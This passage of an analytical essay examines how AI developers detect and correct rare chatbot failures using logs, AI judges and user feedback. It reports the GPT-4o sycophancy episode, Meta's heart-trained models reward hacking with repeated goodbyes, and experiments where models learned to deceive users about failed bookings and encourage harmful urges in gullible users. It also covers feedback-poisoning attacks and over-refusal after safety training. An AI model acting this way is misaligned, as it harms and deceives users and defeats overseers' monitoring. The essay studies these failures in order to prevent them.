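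Conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Mood is therefore a weak signal of violations. If moods worsened in 10% of conversations, those conversations would contain only about 18% of all violations. If the same doubling applied to a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, it would still occur in only about one in 50,000 of those with a worsening mood. Some failures must produce a much stronger reaction than the average violation, as the macro did, but Sheahan doesn't give figures for separate types.

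As a check, OpenAI compared the clustered diagnoses for different models. In these diagnoses, GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o, which users had complained about on social media, and GPT-5.1 was better than GPT-5 at following instructions. This suggests the judges' diagnoses are sensible. But these differences are common enough for the public to have noticed them, so the check provides little evidence about rare failures.

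OpenAI also compared its models o1, o3 and GPT-5 (oldest to newest) as judges. Each gave conversations a severity score from 0 (no misalignment) to 7. GPT-5's scores were closest to those of human experts, followed by o3's and then o1's. The order was the same for F1, which combines the share of real problems a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Longer reasoning also helped, though less than using a better model. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, had not been capable enough for this kind of auditing.

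The F1 scores don't show how well the judges would do on live traffic. OpenAI deliberately included far more bad behaviour in the test set than occurs in real use, and when failures are rare, even a very good judge produces mostly false alarms.

### A thousand flags for one failure

Suppose that a failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A judge catches 99% of the cases, which is its recall, and wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations. Ten million conversations contain 100 cases. The judge flags 99 of them, plus about 100,000 conversations without the failure, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. If $p$ is the failure's prevalence, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

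$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}$$

For a rare failure, this is close to $pr/f$. Raising recall from 99% to 100% would barely change it, but cutting false alarms by 90% would make it almost ten times as large.

Computer security has also faced this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even if a detector flagged all 20, it could flag only about 1 in 100,000 of the harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. Axelsson expected that staff who saw too many false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

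False alarms also make rare events hard to count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and cautions that small differences in measurement can greatly change such figures. For the failure in the example, misjudging the false-alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point would put the estimate off by 100 times the failure's true prevalence.

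A developer can improve these odds in several ways. The table compares them for a hypothetical ten million conversations, 100 of which contain the failure. In the middle rows, a second judge checks only the conversations the first has flagged, and correctly identifies 95% of the real cases.

| Method | Cases found | False alarms | Correct flags per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, 1% false alarms | 99 | 100,000 | 1 |
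| Second judge, wrong on 1% of the false alarms | 94 | 1,000 | 86 |
| Second judge, wrong on 20% of the false alarms | 94 | 20,000 | 5 |
| One better judge, 0.01% false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 90 |
| One strict judge, one false alarm per million | 20 | 10 | 667 |

A second review works very well if the two judges make unrelated mistakes. But if the first judge mistakes a grim short story for a user in danger, the second may well do the same, especially if both are versions of the same model. Human reviewers make different mistakes, but they don't settle every case. Clinicians rating ChatGPT's responses in mental health conversations as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

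Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. The first stage kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so the stronger model never rated the remaining tenth or so.

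Opus's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The study found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated one conversation in 2,600 as severe, those errors would account for half that figure. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

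Clustering similar conversations reduces how much staff have to read. If the 100,000 false alarms in the first row fall into a thousand themes of about 100 conversations each, the 99 real cases might form one more theme, such as macros that delete too much. Someone could then read ten conversations from each group, about 10,000 in total instead of 100,000, and would probably spot the pattern. Clustering can also protect privacy, because staff can read summaries of groups instead of individual conversations, although Sharma and colleagues noticed that the summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations. It helps least with the rarest failures. A failure with three cases, or one that looks different each time, will probably end up in a larger group about something else.

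False alarms matter less if the aim is to discover a failure rather than count how often it happens. A developer needs only a few clear examples to start working on a fix. A strict judge that flags only the clearest fifth of cases could supply them with hardly any false alarms to read, as the last row shows. But the clearest cases will often be those in which the user explained what went wrong, so a strict judge may add little to what complaints already reveal.

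### Failures that leave no sign

A search for worsening moods would miss failures that leave the user pleased. Among the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs up more often than average. In some of the December conversations, Claude had endorsed a user's belief in a conspiracy, and the user then acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed plotters, but most of these users still believed in the conspiracy afterwards.

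Users can't recognise some other errors. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar drug can't tell that the answer gives the wrong dose, and may thank the assistant for it. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may likewise be satisfied with a plausible but subtly wrong answer about code. A judge model can catch such errors if it can produce the right answer or look it up, but it will approve the answer if it makes the same mistake as the first model.

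User feedback can miss failures that harm a third party, because the victim isn't in the conversation. The person who receives a scam message can't click thumbs down, and the scammer may be happy with it. A judge that checks the assistant's text against written rules could still catch many scam messages, because the requests for them are suspicious. It is much less likely to catch a false accusation in a polite, ordinary letter, because the log may not show that the accusation is false.

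Delayed harm usually doesn't appear in the log either. A security hole in generated code may go unnoticed until someone exploits it a year later. Some users in the Claude study sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted, then returned to say they regretted it. In 0.018% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had acted against their own values like this. They treat the figure as a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never go back and say so. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't connect advice given in one with regret expressed in another. OpenAI calls it a difficult, long-term challenge to recognise risks that become clear only over time, since the signs can be spread over many messages or buried in ordinary ones. Its work on this so far covers only self-harm and harm to others.

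The hardest failures to find are deceptions that leave no trace in the text. A model's report that it checked a contract and found no problems reads the same whether or not it did the work. Records of tool use can expose some lies, such as calculator hacking, where the record shows arithmetic but the model had implied a web search. No such record exists if a model deliberately gives a weaker answer than it could, or leaves out something it knows. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour often depends on the model's written reasoning revealing its intent. They think it generally does so today, but warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intent.

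### Can judges find what users miss?

Sheahan argues that AI judges can find some of these failures, including problems that users seemed unable to notice. The published evidence is thin. In five of Sheahan's seven examples, the user was visibly annoyed with the assistant or its results, so a simpler search for complaints might have found those failures. The other two are the gift card messages and a conversation in which the assistant advised a user on making a girl cry. In both, the judge found a problem that the user hadn't raised, but only because the user seemed distressed for some other reason. Sheahan doesn't say how many failures users missed, or how many the judges missed. One way to measure how many the judges miss would be to plant known failures in the logs and count how many they find.

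Searches that don't start from the user's mood provide better evidence that rare failures can be found in the logs. In many of the conversations Sharma and colleagues found, users were content, and Potts and Sudhof's judge identified tens of thousands of failures that users didn't react to. But Sharma and colleagues told their models which patterns to look for. Potts and Sudhof measured reliability mainly by whether two AI models agreed. The models agreed on 94% of labels, but both could be wrong about a label they agreed on.

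Potts and Sudhof also used judges far more capable than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote the answers. They acknowledge that this gap is a problem for monitoring the newest models in real time, when a much stronger judge isn't available. Sheahan expects detection to improve as models do. The comparison of o1, o3 and GPT-5 supports this only in part. The better judges found more faults, but all three judged the same replies, written by GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the result doesn't show that judges will keep up as the models they judge improve too.

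## Is user feedback a sound training signal?

A conversation with a deployed model can give the developer a prompt, a judgement of the reply, or both. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they feel so much better they have stopped taking their heart medication. The chatbot congratulates them, and they click thumbs up. The prompt is valuable because it describes a real and dangerous situation that contractors might never have thought of, but the thumbs up is worse than no label because training on it makes the model more likely to congratulate the next person who does this. If the developer keeps the prompt but asks a doctor to judge the reply, they can train the model on the case without reinforcing the mistake.

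The third premise of the argument for deployment is that whoever labels rare cases does so correctly. This depends largely on whether users supply only the prompts or the judgements as well. OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's prompts from customers but paid contractors to judge the responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta combined both approaches in a single training run. Meta scored replies to one set of prompts, from annotators and users, with a reward model trained on annotators' choices. It scored replies to another set, from users only, by how likely users were to react with a heart.

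### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear even when this was dishonest or bad for them. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Because the changes were made together, the episode isn't a clean test of training on ratings.

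OpenAI's offline tests of the new model looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns, and later said this was "the wrong call".

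The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, even though user feedback had probably helped to cause the fault. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

The A/B test could not reveal the fault because it measured much the same thing that training had increased. If flattery earns more thumbs up, it raises both the reward and the test result. An average also hides what happens to a small group. Suppose flattery raises approval from 80% to 82% in ordinary conversations, but one conversation in a thousand is with someone in a crisis, for whom flattery is harmful. Even if all of those people clicked thumbs down, overall approval would still rise to 81.9%.

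Many users who have been misled by a model would probably still click thumbs up. In the Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied, conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief got more approval than average. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their own values or adopted moral judgements that weren't really theirs, and these transcripts often contained signs of regret. Ratings are thus informative about harm only if users recognise it before they rate, and are otherwise misleading.

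Individual messages can be just as easy to misread. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025 from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the emails sounded like praise but were a warning, because the chatbot was endorsing delusions and helping people try to contact ghosts. The emails arrived a month before the update, so the new reward can't have been the only cause.

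### Training on hearts

Meta's experiment shows more clearly how ratings affect a model, because Han and colleagues varied only the weight given to ratings. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a reply with a heart, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. Meta trained a reward model on a million replies to predict these reactions. It then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different weight on predicted hearts but the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

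| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The models learned this association. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and the one that weighted hearts more heavily sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user whose message was unclear. This is reward hacking, which Cursor has also had to deal with when training on its users' behaviour.

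The reward model predicted users' reactions very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on hearts, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of real hearts. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down correct refusals. Meta left these cases in its training data and relied on the separate safety reward to correct for them. The experiment therefore supports using user ratings as one of several training signals, at a low weight.

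Ratings are especially scarce for rare prompts. At 500 million conversations a day, with one reply each, a kind of prompt that occurs once in a million conversations would appear 500 times a day and get about one heart every two days. The hearts in Meta's data were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A reward model trained on them has to extrapolate from common prompts to rare ones, as it would with a fixed dataset.

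### Learning to treat a few users differently

Training on user ratings can also create rare failures. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) demonstrated this in an early controlled experiment with simulated users.

The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already had safety training. It talked with another language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then trained the model on these with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad rather than from pairs. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

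| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that always fails | Conversations that didn't mention the error | Say that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky action | Conversations in which they had taken the action and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks, so that more users took the action |
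| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had almost always behaved well outside the advice setting. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population, in which most users rewarded sound advice and a minority still rewarded harmful encouragement. The model could read background notes on each user, which contained hints that the exploitable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

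The model could learn to target gullible users without hints that they were gullible. In a population where half the users were exploitable, researchers replaced those hints with an irrelevant difference between the two groups, a preference for red or blue things, and the model learned to target the exploitable users even faster. When the users' opening messages were identical and only the later conversation gave any clue, the model behaved harmfully with 75% of exploitable users and 20% of the others.

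A small calculation shows why a 2% minority is enough. Suppose that encouraging a harmful urge raises an exploitable user's rating from 5 to 9 but lowers anyone else's from 7 to 2. A model that encourages everyone changes its average rating by

$$0.02 \times 4 - 0.98 \times 5 = -4.82$$

so training would steer it away from doing that. A model that encourages only the exploitable users gains $0.02 \times 4 = 0.08$ and loses nothing elsewhere. The gain is small, but no other user's rating counts against it. All the model needs is some clue in the conversation to tell the two groups apart. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about who will judge a reply.

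This kind of failure is hard to detect. If one conversation in a thousand is about a harmful urge and 2% of those involve an exploitable user, it occurs in at most 1 in 50,000 conversations. The affected users are pleased, so they don't complain. A search for worsening moods would miss them, and the developer's measure of average approval would rise. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were exploitable, their scores did not differ.

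#### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was under control.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of the filter, including one that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filtered model stopped claiming false success and steered users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't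 see the tool's error messages. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable guide. When the researchers let a trained model reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Its reasoning quite often showed a willingness to manipulate people, which a monitor might catch, but rarely showed an openly harmful motive.

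#### How far the simulation carries over

Williams and colleagues set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, and don't estimate how often it would. They acknowledge that some settings are unrealistic. Real booking tools usually work, and risky actions don't reliably leave people happier with their chatbot. The models were small, and training optimised for ratings without the separate helpfulness and safety rewards that a company like Meta uses. The selection rule may also have exaggerated the minority's influence. If all the exploitable users' conversations had ranked in the top sixteenth, 2% of users would have supplied almost a third of the positive examples. But a keen minority could be similarly over-represented in real data, because people who rate chatbots aren't a random sample.

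Later evidence from real products supports parts of the result. GPT-4o became more sycophantic after OpenAI added ratings to its rewards, Meta's models learned to exploit a quirk in how people give hearts, and Claude's users approved of some conversations that put them at risk. None of these cases shows a released model learning to single out vulnerable users. That danger remains plausible and has experimental support, and it would be hard to detect from outside a company.

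### Noise and sabotage

Some rating errors are accidental. If users click the wrong button 20% of the time, the majority of a thousand ratings of the same reply will almost certainly be right, but the majority of three will be wrong about 10% of the time. Random errors are therefore much less of a problem for a popular chatbot on common requests than on rare ones.

Other errors don't average out, however many ratings there are. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined feedback that users express in conversation, such as "Great job!" or a request to fix something. It used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, in which people talk to chatbots partly to test them. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS-Chat-1M they were also of lower quality, and many came from users who were trying to get the model to break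 its safety rules and praised it when it did. A developer who rewarded whatever users praise would train the model to comply with these attempts.

This feedback is also hard to identify automatically. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every user message in a set of conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

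Users can also give false ratings deliberately. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM Hypnosis* that a user with access only to prompts and rating buttons could cause a model trained on those ratings to state invented facts, repeat false financial news or write insecure code. A few hundred interactions were enough, and the model's general abilities hardly changed, so routine tests would not have detected the attack. The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and a simulated training process. In one experiment, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, a far larger share than one person could have in a major company's data.

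An attacker who submits false ratings on an obscure topic competes mainly with the few honest ratings on that topic. If a topic comes up in one of every ten million conversations, or 50 times a day, and users rate 2% of conversations, it gets one honest rating a day, so 200 false ones would outnumber half a year's worth. Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute would help, although an attacker can open more accounts. Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, in which case adding honest ratings on other topics would offer little protection.

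### Other judges for users' prompts

A developer can avoid most of these problems by taking only the prompts from users and getting the judgements elsewhere. Liu and colleagues provide a rough comparison. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on WildChat conversations in several ways, then tested them on WildBench, a set of demanding requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the responses, and higher scores are better.

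| Training data from WildChat | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original replies, rewarded if praised and penalised if criticised | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers to random prompts | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers to prompts that had drawn complaints | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers, written to address the complaints | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on users' prompts with a stronger model's answers worked much better than training on users' prompts with users' verdicts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-4o-mini was far more capable than the models being trained, and a company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. Training on answers written to address users' complaints did worse than training on answers that ignored them. But on an easier benchmark, MT-Bench, the answers addressing complaints did best in three of the four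 comparisons, so Liu and colleagues call their results mixed.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that AI graders may be part of the reason complaints looked so unhelpful. Gemini 3 Flash planted four kinds of error, one at a time, in 500 good answers, which gave 2,000 faulty ones. For example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts lost its condition, so it would delete all accounts. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each revised the faulty answers, with or without a simulated complaint explaining the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without the complaint and 96% with it, while Qwen3-8B fixed 43% and 78%. Complaints from 1,000 real conversations also helped, raising the share fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

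Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare pairs of revisions without seeing the complaint. In real conversations where only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and in 54% when Qwen3-8B had. (The remainder includes ties.) Judges did worst on errors that similar models couldn't fix unaided, and gave too much weight to improvements in style.

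The figures for real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors. A revision counted as a fix if an AI judge thought it had addressed the complaint, which favours whichever model had seen the complaint. The judge also agreed poorly with human reviewers on real conversations, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on planted errors (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Even so, AI grading of rare cases has a serious problem, since a user may know something that neither the model nor its judge does.

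Expert human judges cost more, and they often disagree, as Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers did. Models can also learn to exploit them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues point to experiments in which a model trained on human evaluators' judgements learned to mislead them about factual and coding questions. Even better-chosen judgements may not reduce a problem. Sharma and colleagues generated replies to 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over users' decisions or confirming their false beliefs. They then selected the replies that scored highest with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The selected replies did these things about as often as replies chosen at random. Selecting replies this way is better than relying on users' ratings, which tend to favour such replies, but it wouldn't correct the fault.

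### Waiting for a better verdict

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight. People who follow bad advice may rate it differently a month later. Sharma and colleagues found low ratings where users expressed regret, which suggests that delayed ratings would catch some harms that immediate ones miss, though not false beliefs that users still hold.

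How sound user feedback is depends largely on what companies measure. They can easily count returning users, but people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. According to The Decoder's summary of the *New York Times* investigation, a version of the April 2025 update won OpenAI's A/B tests because users returned more often, while the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. In Meta's data, new users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. Han and colleagues took this as a reason to train on hearts, but the resulting model said goodbye too often. They also warn that it is difficult for a reward model to predict retention from individual replies.

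Waiting for a verdict also adds to the latency, so more users run into the failure before training can even begin.

### Using what users write

A follow-up message contains more information than a click, and a model can often work out from it what went wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn this ability into a training method. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers in a full sentence, and the user objects. The method then compares how probable the model finds each word of its original answer with and without knowledge of the objection:

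$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's follow-up, $y_i$ is the $i$-th word or word fragment of the answer, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it. If the objection lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 0.5 to 0.05, $A_i$ is about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely. The word "yes" keeps roughly the same probability, so training barely changes it, whereas a thumbs down would have penalised the whole answer.

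Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations in this way raised each of Qwen3-8B's five benchmark scores by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on one of these scores but got slightly worse at hard technical prompts. These results are encouraging for noisy, unlabelled data, though the benchmarks consist of fairly ordinary tasks.

The method still relies on the user's view of the answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, it maximises the hidden reward of whichever user is in the conversation. If that user wants flattery, the method could train the model to flatter, and more precisely than a thumbs up would.

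The most cautious option is to use complaints only to choose which conversations to review, and to have someone else decide the right answer. OpenAI's search for worsening moods works this way. A false complaint then wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't train the model directly, and praise for a harmful reply has no effect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide some support for this use. Even a complaint that said only that something was wrong raised the share of planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed from 86% to 90%. The evidence from training is weaker. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, training on prompts that had drawn complaints was no better than training on random ones on WildBench, and on MT-Bench it helped only Vicuna.

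Reviewers also have to decide whether a complaint should change the model for everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify real complaints, and it classified only 48% as relevant to all users who might ask the same question. One of the remaining complaints came from a user who asked for a pasta recipe, received one, and then objected that it should have been vegan.

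## Does training on deployment data correct rare failures?

Training on a reviewer's good answer to a rare request may hardly change the model, because it is one example among millions. If the developer gives that example more weight in training, the model may generalize too broadly and start refusing ordinary requests that resemble the rare one.

### How much a rare case counts

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its average loss over the data. If cases of kind $i$ make up a share $p_i$ of the examples and call for an average adjustment $g_i$, the total adjustment is

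$$\sum_i w_i\, p_i\, g_i$$

Under uniform sampling every weight $w_i$ is 1, so a kind of case that makes up one millionth of the data supplies about one millionth of the training signal. Examples that the model gets wrong change it more, but even if these rare cases had a hundred times the usual effect, their share would be only 0.01%.

Suppose a developer trains on a million conversations, and a failure occurs on average once in a million. There is a 37% chance that the data doesn't contain it. If the developer finds 100 cases in a larger set of logs and adds them, those cases make up 0.01% of the data. Repeating each one 100 times raises this to about 1%, but the model may then memorise the hundred prompts instead of learning what they have in common. Rewording the prompts and sampling new responses reduces that risk. If the model is an agent, the sampling needs to happen in a sandbox.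 Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test.

A developer who oversamples rare cases to measure them corrects for the oversampling afterwards. Applying the same correction in training, by scaling down each rare example's loss in proportion, would return a one-in-a-million failure to one-millionth of the training signal. To change the model's behaviour, the developer has to skip the correction or weight each failure by the harm it does. With harm weights, a one-in-a-million mistake that is 10,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one would get about 1% of the signal.

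In one robotics experiment, extra practice reduced rare failures. *BlinkMimic* (2026) describes a program that learns to make a humanoid robot copy recorded movements. Most of its late failures came from one clip, a roll on the floor followed by standing up. Several fixes made no difference, including adding real data from the points of failure to the program's learned simulation. The developers then made the program practise its rare failures more often, and failures in three training runs fell from 23, 22 and 10 to 2, 10 and 2, which met a target they had registered in advance. But it is obvious when a robot fails to stand up, and the developers already knew which movement to practise.

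Oversampling all failures equally can backfire, because some types of failure are much rarer than others. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, fine-tuned a model to grade chatbots' replies to people in distress. About 17% of the examples were failures, so they included each failure three times. But 92% of the failures involved unsafe advice or poor boundaries, such as encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot, and the grader learned to mark down advice and boundaries indiscriminately. Its overall agreement with the target scores fell below the original model's. When they oversampled only the other, rarer types of failure, agreement rose to 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the original model (1 is perfect).

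### The cost to ordinary requests

Over-weighting does the most damage when a dangerous request looks like many harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 people ask what dose of a painkiller is dangerous. One is at risk of self-harm, and the other 999 are worried parents, students and so on. Count a needless refusal as one unit of harm and a harmful answer as 100. If the model can't tell these people apart, answering everyone does 100 units of harm and refusing everyone does 999, so it should answer.

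If the training data contains the dangerous case 100 times instead of once, answering everyone appears to do 10,000 units of harm. The model therefore learns to refuse everyone, which raises the actual harm from 100 units to 999. A model that could recognise the person at risk from earlier messages would do better than either policy. So the developer needs examples that teach the model to tell the cases apart, as well as examples of the failure.

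*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) measured how training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. Training Qwen3-8B, a small model, to refuse about 40,000 requests for political manipulation raised its refusal rate on such requests from 9% to 85%. It also raised the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, from 2% to 74%. Training on pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, greatly reduced this side effect. On held-out pairs, refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 92% to 88%.

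Meta faced the same trade-off with its chat model Llama 2. The *Llama 2* report (2023) calls safety "inherently a long-tail problem". Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added up to 100,000 safety examples, built from prompts that annotators wrote to provoke bad answers. As the safety data grew, the worst responses gradually disappeared and average helpfulness held steady, at least as scored by Meta's own reward models. With all the safety data, the model needlessly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. At 500 million conversations a day, though, that would be 250,000 needless refusals, which could easily outnumber the rare failures prevented.

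Needless refusals were much more common on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that bigger models are better at distinguishing harmful prompts from borderline ones. The quality of the examples also matters. In *DataRx* (2026), raising the share of examples from a noisy safety dataset made models less safe.

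### Training on users' conversations

Cursor, the coding tool, retrains its model Composer on users' behaviour and can release a new version about every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results haven't got significantly worse.

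In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. This is good evidence that live training can improve ordinary performance, but the figures are averages. If users were dissatisfied after 10% of replies, a 3.13% fall would bring that rate to 9.7%. Eliminating or doubling a failure that occurs in one of every million replies would change the rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points, which would be hard to see.

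The short cycle also makes it harder to accumulate rare cases. Jackson and colleagues train almost entirely on responses from the current version of the model (on-policy data), because training on older responses is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If each cycle included a million interactions, it would contain about one example of a one-in-a-million failure. Collecting 100 examples would take about three weeks, and by then most would come from outdated versions. If a separate judge scored the responses, a developer could keep the prompts and have the current model answer them again. That doesn't work when the reward comes from the user, who is no longer there to react to the new answer.

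Two studies used public WildChat conversations instead of data from a live product. Jin, Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at Meta (*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, 2025). In one method, the model rewrote a poor answer using the user's follow-up message, then learned to prefer the rewrite. In the other, it learned from a reward model that had a summary of the user's preferences. The table compares each method with a version that used neither the follow-ups nor the preferences. Higher scores are better, and the last column comes from an AI judge simulating how users would rate the answers.

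| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Simulated user ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 21.3 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites without the follow-up | 34.7 | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 35.2 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Generic reward model | 77.0 | 64.4 | 47.9 |
| Reward model with the user's preferences | 77.9 | 64.3 | 51.3 |

Nearly all the improvement on the two general benchmarks came without the information about users. That information helped more with the simulated ratings, which partly measure how well an answer suits the individual. Training on conversations from 1,268 users also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten, which supports collecting data from many people.

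Jin and colleagues found that the rewrites brought little benefit unless they discarded any that a reward model scored below the original answer. This filter is sensible for noisy data, but it could remove the rare cases in which the user is right and the reward model is wrong. López-Ávila and colleagues had a similar problem when generating examples of refusals. The usual procedure would have dropped the 20% of their prompts, possibly the hardest ones, for which a single attempt failed. Repeated attempts reduced this share to 0.2%.

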